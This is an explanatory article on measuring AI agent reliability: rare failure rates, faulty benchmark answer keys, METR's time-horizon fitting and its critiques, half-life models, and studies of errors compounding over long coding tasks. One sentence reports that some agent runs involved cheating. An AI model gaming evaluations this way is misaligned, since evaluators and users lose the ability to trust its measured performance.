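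Estimating a tiny failure rate precisely takes even more runs than showing that it is below a given limit. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 runs without a failure would support 99.999% reliability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million samples.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task are weak evidence about other tasks. Suppose an agent passes all six runs of each of the 66 very short tasks in METR's 2025 suite. Those 396 passes would be enough to support a 99% success rate if they were independent. But if the agent either always or never succeeds at a given task, they amount to only 66 observations, and the agent could still fail 4.4% of similar tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that model failures follow systematic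 patterns instead of being spread evenly, which is a reason to worry about this.

Testing each task only once is also unreliable. Kovalenko and Redchych compared pairs of runs of the same open model under conditions that turned out to make no difference, and between 22 and 147 of the 800 BFCL verdicts changed from one run to the other.

### Wrong answer keys

If 2% of a test's answer keys are wrong and the grader rejects correct answers to those questions, a perfect agent would score 98%. An agent with 99.9% reliability would score about 97.9%, and one with 99% reliability about 97.0%. The less reliable agent actually fails ten times as often, but its recorded failure rate is only 1.4 times as high (3.0% against 2.1%). Running both on the same questions may still show which is better, but not how reliable either one is, unless the evaluator knows exactly how many keys are wrong. More runs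 don't help, because the same keys are wrong each time.

Real benchmarks often have more errors than this. *PluginEval* (2026), a test of function calling, had three people review 300 of its reference annotations, and each found faults in 3% to 4% of them. Princeton's page for the full set of airline tasks, *Benchmark*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. No agent listed there exceeds 58.8% accuracy on all 50, but one reaches 83.1% on the 26 without known problems.

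One of the wrong answer keys that Vaghasiya and colleagues found was for a task in which a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of the others. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. It failed because the grader required the reply to contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling.

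Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts read the complete record of each run. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 20% of 200 BFCL tasks and 9.8% of 112 τ²-bench tasks. Vaghasiya and colleagues also promote their own benchmark, so they have an interest in finding faults in others. Still, even a tenth of the error rate they report for BFCL, or 2%, would be too high for measuring 99% reliability.

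Correcting errors in answer keys can reveal model failures that those errors had hidden. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still made mistakes on primary-school maths problems. This cleaning takes human work, but a model can help. For *Switchcraft* (2026), GPT-5 checked 506 reference calls and proposed corrections, which a person then accepted, declined or edited. This saves time, but an error in the key can be missed if the checking model makes the same mistake.

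### Why METR reports no 99% time horizon

Measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, almost none of them broken. METR adds that it would also require very short tasks, which are harder to design and time.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If the same curve continued to 99%, the 99% horizon would be roughly 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or around 35 seconds for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. They regard tasks of under a minute as tests of the knowledge a software engineer needs, which require no agency. Tasks begin to resemble the easiest meaningful step of a real software project at around ten minutes. A 99% horizon of 35 seconds would therefore depend mostly on the agent's answers to questions such as which file probably contains a password.

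METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. This is plausible, but METR has not measured it.

The difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability per call matters a great deal for long tasks. If a project needs 500 calls and a single uncorrected error ruins it, an agent with 99% reliability would finish less than 1% of the time, and one with 99.9% reliability would finish about 61% of the time. Both would score close to 100% on a test of a hundred short tasks.

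### Testing a call on its own

A test of a single call also usually starts with a short, clean request, while an agent making its five-hundredth call in a project has to keep track of a long record of earlier commands, outputs and mistakes. Such tests can therefore make agents look more reliable than they would be in the middle of a project.

Isolated tests can also make agents look less reliable than they are, because the agents have no chance to recover from errors. If an agent misspells an argument in real work, the function usually returns an error and the agent can try again, but a test that compares one call with a reference records a failure. The benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues lets agents correct a failed call and counts first-attempt successes separately from successes after a repair. Evaluators need both numbers because an agent that corrects nearly all of its errors may do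 better on a long task than one that makes fewer errors but never notices them.

Fixed overheads also matter more in short tests, which is why METR timed its shortest tasks on a special web page. Ten extra seconds make a three-second task appear more than four times as long but add only about 0.1% to a two-hour task. The software that reads the agent's output can also determine the result. Phi-4-mini, a small model by Microsoft, scored zero on BFCL's multi-turn conversations because the benchmark's standard decoder for that model did not recognise any tool calls in its output.

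## From success rates to a time horizon

When an agent has attempted every task in a suite, the evaluator has a success rate for each one. The tasks range from questions that take a person a second to projects that take 30 hours. METR converts these rates into a single time horizon by fitting a curve. For agents that solve most of the suite, the choice of curve and tasks can change the result by several hours.

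### The curve

METR first turns every run into a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but others give a score, such as the accuracy of a model the agent trained. On the scored HCAST tasks, a run succeeds if it reaches the target score that METR also set for its human contractors. Partial progress on the hardest tasks therefore usually counts as a failure. The horizon also depends on how METR counts runs in which the agent cheated.

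Kwa and colleagues then model the agent's chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%, whatever the slope.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

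p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^b.

Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 2^b, where b is the slope. The odds halve with a slope of 1 and fall by a factor of about 1.5 with a slope of 0.6. On this curve, every doubling is therefore an equal step in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b).

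For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. An agent with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 240 × 1/4 = 60 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the multiplier is (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

| Human time | Success with slope 1 | Success with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
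| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 80 hours | 5% | 14% |

Both slopes occur in practice. In an early version of the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a slope of about 1. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which implies a slope of about 0.6.

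The 80% horizon is read off a curve fitted to results on all the tasks, and that curve has only two adjustable numbers. Suppose the agent with a slope of 1 improves from 20% to 30% on 16-hour tasks and stays the same on everything else. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon falls below an hour even though the agent has not become worse at any task. Thomas Kwa acknowledges this problem in his note on limitations for METR and says that a more flexible curve would be better. METR kept the simpler curve partly because it is easy to understand and partly because the suite has too few tasks to fit many more numbers.

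The main argument for the logistic curve is that it fits the results fairly well. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in tasks' success rates, averaged across all models. The fit is visibly worse at about one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins and success rates drop suddenly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same curve to mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The logistic curve is therefore a convenient summary, and its good fit is not evidence about why agents fail.

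### Weights and intervals

A computer finds the h and b that make the observed results most probable. It does this separately for each agent, by maximising

Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over all tasks, S is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, p is the success rate on the curve and w is the task's weight. Failures on supposedly easy tasks have a large effect on this sum. If the curve puts the chance of success at 99.9%, a failed run contributes log(0.001), or −6.9. A failed run on a task with a 50% chance contributes only −0.7.

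METR weights the tasks because many are variations on one another. The roughly 230 tasks in the current suite belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Sixteen versions of one data-processing job are weaker evidence about an agent than sixteen unrelated jobs, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. Each task in a family of sixteen gets a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as one task and counting it as sixteen. Barry found that removing the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

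METR calculates the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random resamples of its data. For each repetition, it draws task families at random, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the runs within each task, fits the curve again and records the new horizon. After 10,000 repetitions, it discards the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the horizons, and the range of the rest is the 95% confidence interval.

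The intervals are wide. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks METR included and how the runs turned out, not for errors in the human times or the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

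Luck in the choice of tasks affects all agents in a similar way. If METR's two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy, every agent that can do some of them gets too long a horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one agent's horizon. To find the trend, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. In the 2025 paper, the slope gave a doubling time of 207 days (interval 166 to 240).

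### What a 50% horizon means for one task

A two-hour horizon could mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing any two-hour task, or that it always completes half of them and never the rest. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was in between. METR found that, among tasks near that length, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and sometimes passed the rest.

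Other models' results are also more consistent than would be expected from the curve alone. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen grouped all the runs by AI system and task, and found that in 83% of the groups, the runs all succeeded or all failed. If each run had succeeded independently with the probability on the fitted curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of them.

This consistency matters to anyone who needs an agent to succeed repeatedly. If every run were an independent draw from the curve, an agent would need an 84% success rate to have an even chance of four successes in a row. Its horizon for four successes would then be about 5 times shorter than its ordinary horizon with a slope of 1, and 16 times shorter with a slope of 0.6. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's runs by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes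 was on average only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. An agent that has completed a two-hour task once will therefore probably complete it again. For the same reason, a second attempt after a failure helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

### Typical tasks and average success

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, which makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks that each take a person 15 minutes, and its chances of success are 99%, 95%, 80%, 45% and 14%. Its chance on the middle task is 80%, but its average over all five is 67%. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes if it refers to a typical task, but it must be shorter if it refers to average success over all tasks of a given length.

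The average is below 80% because an agent's chance of success can be at most 20 points above 80% on an easy task, but up to 80 points below it on a hard one. At 50%, the differences above and below can cancel out. For example, an agent with chances of 96%, 83%, 50%, 17% and 4% on five tasks averages 50%, the same as its chance on the middle task.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated both kinds of 80% horizon using a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was about 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on average, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR reported the typical version and so overstated what agents can do at 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten.

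Kwa replied that METR's figure is closer to the average, because METR fits the curve to all runs on all tasks, including unusually hard ones. METR never estimates which task is typical for its length, so it cannot report a figure for typical tasks. Moss conceded that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's number matches the average either.

Kwa's reply settles what METR is trying to estimate, but the size of the average 80% horizon is still disputed. Barry built his own statistical model and got average 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models, whereas Moss's are many times shorter. Barry suspects much of the difference comes from tasks METR never timed. Errors in the estimated human times for these tasks make tasks of the same nominal length look more varied than they are, which lowers Moss's average. Someone deciding whether to give an agent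 a new 15-minute task needs the average horizon, since they usually can't tell beforehand whether the task is typical.

### How the choice of tasks changes the result

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which increased the total from 170 to 228. It then measured some of the same models again. Their 50% horizons, in minutes, changed as follows:

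| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November version of GPT-4 on the original suite and 59 times on the new one. METR had also replaced the software that runs the evaluations, but it attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs. Because the estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR reused its old estimates for the models released before 2023.

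METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals. An exception is the November GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The larger suite made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate and is now 2.3 times.

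shash42 (2025) objected in the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* that very few tasks determine a leading model's score. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's suite contained only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the previous six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets.

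The reply defends the long-run trend well, but it doesn't help with the score of a single model, which can depend heavily on a few tasks. When Barry removed the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench research-engineering tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

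Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising a program or model, so Barry considers the high scores legitimate. Legitimate or not, the high scores on a handful of tasks of one kind added almost five hours to the model's horizon.

### The March 2026 correction and other curves

Until March 2026, METR's fitting program made all the curves too flat. It subtracted a penalty proportional to b² from the sum it maximised, a technique called regularisation that is used to prevent extreme results when data are scarce, but the penalty was too strong. Correcting it shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

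A strong agent succeeds on most of the suite, so most of the evidence about it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve falls more gently from those high success rates and reaches 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the agent's horizon. For weak agents, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than the horizon, and the penalty tended to shorten it.

The corrected fit can still be too flat. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, but the logistic curve gives a strong agent almost no chance of doing so. Each of these failures lowers the sum so much that the best fit is a flatter curve. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than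 two hours.

A good measure of ability should not fall when an agent makes fewer mistakes, but the 50% horizon can. Among the models Barry checked, it fell substantially only for Claude Opus 4.6.

Barry also fitted about ten other kinds of curve. One allows a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks. Others fall more gradually at the ends, and some are smoothed averages of the success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80% horizon was about twice the shortest. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increased the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

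To compare the curves, Barry removed one family of tasks at a time and used the remaining data to predict an agent's results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. With a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so reporting both adds nothing to a comparison between agents.

Errors in the human times also add uncertainty. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true time, and 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be too high than too low, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. When he capped all human times at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

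Barry also added random errors to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without errors. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and for leading models he cannot rule out any correction between zero and a 60% reduction.

Most of these changes lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. The estimate still stays inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices.

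### The ceiling

If an agent succeeded on every run of every task in the suite, a longer horizon would always fit the results better, so there would be no best estimate. Agents that fail few tasks come close to this. Some bootstrap resamples include even fewer of those failures, and the fitted curve then falls to 50% only at task lengths far beyond the longest in the suite. This is how METR got an upper limit of 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 from a suite whose longest tasks take about 30 hours.

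Joel Becker of METR said in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task could have changed the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 to 8 or 20 hours. Lee points out that this makes it hard to know whether progress sped up in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but a doubling is well within the error Becker describes.

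METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its results page in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If an agent always succeeds on three of five such tasks and always fails the other two, the 95% interval for its success rate on tasks of that length runs from 15% to 95%. Running the agent more often on the same five tasks would not narrow this interval.

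A strong agent succeeds on nearly all the shorter tasks, so they cannot make up for the missing long ones. They do provide information about the slope, but Barry's experiment with the easy tasks shows how misleading that information can be near the ceiling. Measuring strong agents requires longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

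### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR plots the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling covers the same distance on the chart. These doublings are equal gains in ability only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems, as the logistic curve assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve that the data could bend, as long as difficulty never fell with human time. In its simpler version, their model is

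log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log t),

where a is the ability of one AI system and f, which is the same for all 26 systems, converts human time into difficulty. METR's method amounts to making f a straight line. A second version also gives each task a difficulty of its own, so that one 10-minute task can be harder than another.

They tested both versions by fitting them to about four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. On all 12 accuracy measures, both versions predicted better than a logistic curve with a shared slope, the best curve Barry had tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The evidence is much stronger for all models together than for any single model, where the differences are mostly within the margin of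 error.

Because the fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability can greatly lengthen the horizon in that range. This may partly explain why the estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions moved so much when METR changed its task suite.

By METR's version 1.1 figures, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is 5.9 doublings. About three of these lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes, so roughly half of the apparent progress took place where each doubling required a smaller gain in ability. Doublings are therefore not equal steps on this part of the scale, and a steady doubling time does not show that ability grew at a steady rate.

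Moss saw too little curvature in the same relation to abandon the straight line, although the difficulty of individual tasks was widely scattered around it. Nguyen and Fithian have better evidence because they tested their curve on tasks left out of the fit.

METR's chart may still be a good record of agents' relative ability, but with misleading labels in minutes on part of its vertical axis. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores themselves (a in the formula), rescaled to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The points almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996) and were visibly closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. The straight-line method uses an agent's results on the whole suite, so the flat stretch has only a limited effect on the agent's ranking and its distance from other agents. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the published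 horizons have grown exponentially.

It is harder to say whether that growth will continue at the same rate. Moss fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 results, and they all fit about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the average forecast for when models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month was September 2028. With accelerating growth, it was November 2027. With a curve that levels off, models almost never reached that horizon.

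These forecasts also assume that the relation between human time and difficulty stays the same on tasks far longer than any in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect this. The curve could flatten again after 30 hours, and horizons would then rise quickly with little gain in ability. If it became steeper instead, horizons would rise more slowly.

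## Predicting long tasks from short ones

Long tasks are expensive to build, run and time, so evaluators would like to predict an agent's success on them from cheaper tests of their parts. The arithmetic is simple, but its assumptions often don't hold in real projects.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent has to get all of them right, and each one succeeds with probability p. The chance of completing the whole task is then

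P = p^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten steps and a 37% chance of completing a hundred. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the agent's chance of success falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 138 at 99.5%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.5%, for example, is hard to see in a test of single steps.

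The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that they are all equally difficult, and that the agent cannot repair a mistake. Averaging p across tasks can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step of one four-step task and a 65% chance for each step of another. Its average is 80% per step, which predicts 41% success on whole tasks. But it completes the first task 81% of the time and the second 18%, an average of 50%. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the step probabilities within each task before averaging across tasks.

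### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results without dividing the tasks into steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Success then decays with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which is also its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An hour-long task can count as six ten-minute tasks or sixty one-minute tasks, because only the total matters.

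The model has one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The horizon at success rate p is

t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. The model also explains why METR's 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at the same pace, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

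The half-life model did much worse on Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated Opus's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Given the 50% estimate, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. Starting from the 27 minutes instead, it predicts a 50% horizon of 84 minutes.

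### Why the half-life prediction missed

Some of the gap may come from METR's method. METR derives both horizons from one logistic curve, and depending on the curve's slope, the 80% horizon can be almost any fraction of the 50% horizon. METR's curves were also too flat until it corrected them in March 2026, which exaggerated the distance between the two horizons. But even if the 50% horizon were 20% shorter, the half-life model would still predict an 80% horizon of 74 minutes. Chance could account for more, since the 95% interval for the 50% horizon started at 1 hour 49 minutes, for which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

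Another possible explanation is that failures become less likely as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton tested this by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data, a standard choice in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the timescale. When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate is highest at the start and falls from there. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. This convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that his constant-rate hypothesis was probably wrong.

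With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer but still too long. Ord had expected this model to have a k closer to the 0.37 of METR's human contractors, which would give about 14 minutes. But Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. Ord found this puzzling and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

A third explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his original paper, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard ones and 16 hours on the easy ones. On three-hour tasks, it succeeds 12.5% of the time on the hard ones and 88% on the easy ones, for an average of 50%. It averages 80% on 40-minute tasks, whereas with a single half-life of three hours it would average 80% on 58-minute tasks.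 The failure rate is constant within every task, but it appears to fall in the average curve because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from easy tasks.

Zhao proved that a curve of success against task length cannot separate these last two explanations if METR's slope is 1 or less, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5. Repeated runs are more informative. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long. The ordinary horizon should then be four times as long as the horizon for four successes, however much tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's data, it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long.

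Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, it found evidence against a constant or falling rate. On the enlarged suite, that evidence disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks METR had timed.

These results assume that runs are independent and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. The data would look the same whether agents become more error-prone during a run or four-hour tasks are more than twice as hard as two-hour tasks because of what they contain. Hamilton's curve may therefore summarise METR's suite well without describing what happens inside a task. It is also uncertain at high reliability, because the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, yet by Ord's account the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's.

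### The horizon residual

Instead of inferring what happens during a long task from a curve, an evaluator can test its stages separately and compare the prediction with results on the whole task. Peng and colleagues set out a procedure for this. The agent attempts each stage from a checkpoint, a saved state in which all the earlier stages are complete. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the success rates on the stages, the prediction for the full task is

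P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The evaluator then runs the agent on the whole task from the beginning and calculates

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

This is the horizon residual. It is zero if the short tests predicted the result correctly, positive if the agent did worse than predicted, and negative if it did better.

Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. Its predicted chance of making all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it makes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

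The evaluator can sometimes find the stages where the shortfall appears. If rᵢ is the success rate at stage i among full runs that passed every earlier stage, the residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) over all stages. In the example, the four repairs might contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. An investigator would start with the third repair because it contributes the most, but the cause could be earlier, such as a change made during the first repair that does no harm until the third.

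An evaluator cannot calculate a residual from short tests alone, and most of the residual's uncertainty comes from the long runs. With 100 runs of each repair and 100 of the full task, Peng and colleagues' approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0. With only ten full runs, one of them successful, the interval is roughly −0.5 to 3.3. This includes zero, so the evaluator could not tell whether the prediction was too high or too low.

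A positive residual narrows down why the agent did worse than predicted, but doesn't identify the cause. Even when no step is harder, success falls with length because more steps have to go right, and multiplying the stage results accounts for this. A long task may also contain harder steps, such as a redesign that affects every part of a program, but lower success on those stages already reduces the prediction. The remaining shortfall may come from accumulated history, when earlier edits, outputs and mistakes make later work harder, or from checkpoints that don't match the states the agent reaches in a real run.

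Peng and colleagues present no experiments of their own. None of the studies they reviewed had carried out the whole procedure, but several had compared agents working from clean states with agents building on their own work.

### Agents that inherit their own changes

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects in 100 chains, nearly all of three bugs. The bugs in a chain appeared one after another in the same project and affected some of the same code. Seven models attempted the chains with three ways of managing their context. In one condition, the evaluators replaced the agent's earlier work with the developers' original fixes before each new bug. In another, the agent kept its own changes to the code but started a new conversation for each bug.

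Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the repaired state and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. Success fell for all 21 combinations of model and context management. The results for GPT-5.5 show that the later bugs were not harder in themselves:

| Position in chain | Earlier bugs correctly fixed | Agent's own changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
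| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

In one chain, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug it was fixing. A later bug affected two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed. With the simplest form of context management, agents failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of those cases, the same agent had fixed the same bug when it started from the repaired state. Jin and colleagues blame the inherited code for all 318 failures, but some probably came from chance differences between runs.

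The difference is much smaller for whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they worked from repaired states and in 17.0% when they kept their own changes. Using the first figure as the prediction gives a horizon residual of only about 0.16. GPT-5.5 fixed the third bug in 28.2% of chains and all the bugs in about 23%, so most of its successes on third bugs came in chains where nothing had gone wrong. A failed fix apparently does great damage to later work, but by then the agent has already failed the whole chain. ChainSWE is therefore good evidence that early failures harm later steps, but much weaker evidence that multiplying step results overestimates success on whole tasks.

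*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied longer sequences. It divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes that add a function or reach some other development goal. Agents either attempted each milestone separately, starting from the original developers' code, or worked through a project in one continuous codebase, receiving each new milestone once they had finished the ones it depended on.

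Scores were above 80% on separate milestones, but the highest score in continuous work was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% in continuous work. The score is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass, and precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. It is not the share of milestones fully completed, which was at most 13.37% in continuous work.

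Compounding alone could produce a drop of this size. If a project had nine milestones in a row, each with an 80% chance of success if all the earlier ones succeeded and no chance otherwise, the agent would complete an average of 38% of them. A fall from 80% to 38% therefore need not mean that agents get worse at individual steps. This example is not an estimate of the residual, because the real projects have branches as well as chains, and a score is not a probability.

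The breakdown of the scores partly supports this. Agents kept implementing new functions at a nearly steady rate, but damage to existing functions accumulated, so their main difficulty in long projects was keeping old code working. A single unrepaired fault can also cause the same tests to fail at one milestone after another.

### Errors in the conversation

In a third condition, Jin and colleagues let agents keep the full record of their earlier work, including dead ends, as well as their code. The average barely changed, from 36.5% to 36.9%, although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. On these tasks, the damage seems to have been in the code, and remembering past conversations better could not undo it.

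Sinha and colleagues found that a record of past mistakes can also cause new ones. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so the models only had to carry out simple steps and keep track of a running result. They then varied the share of wrong answers in the history, kept its format the same, and measured accuracy at the same turn. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible, but letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect.

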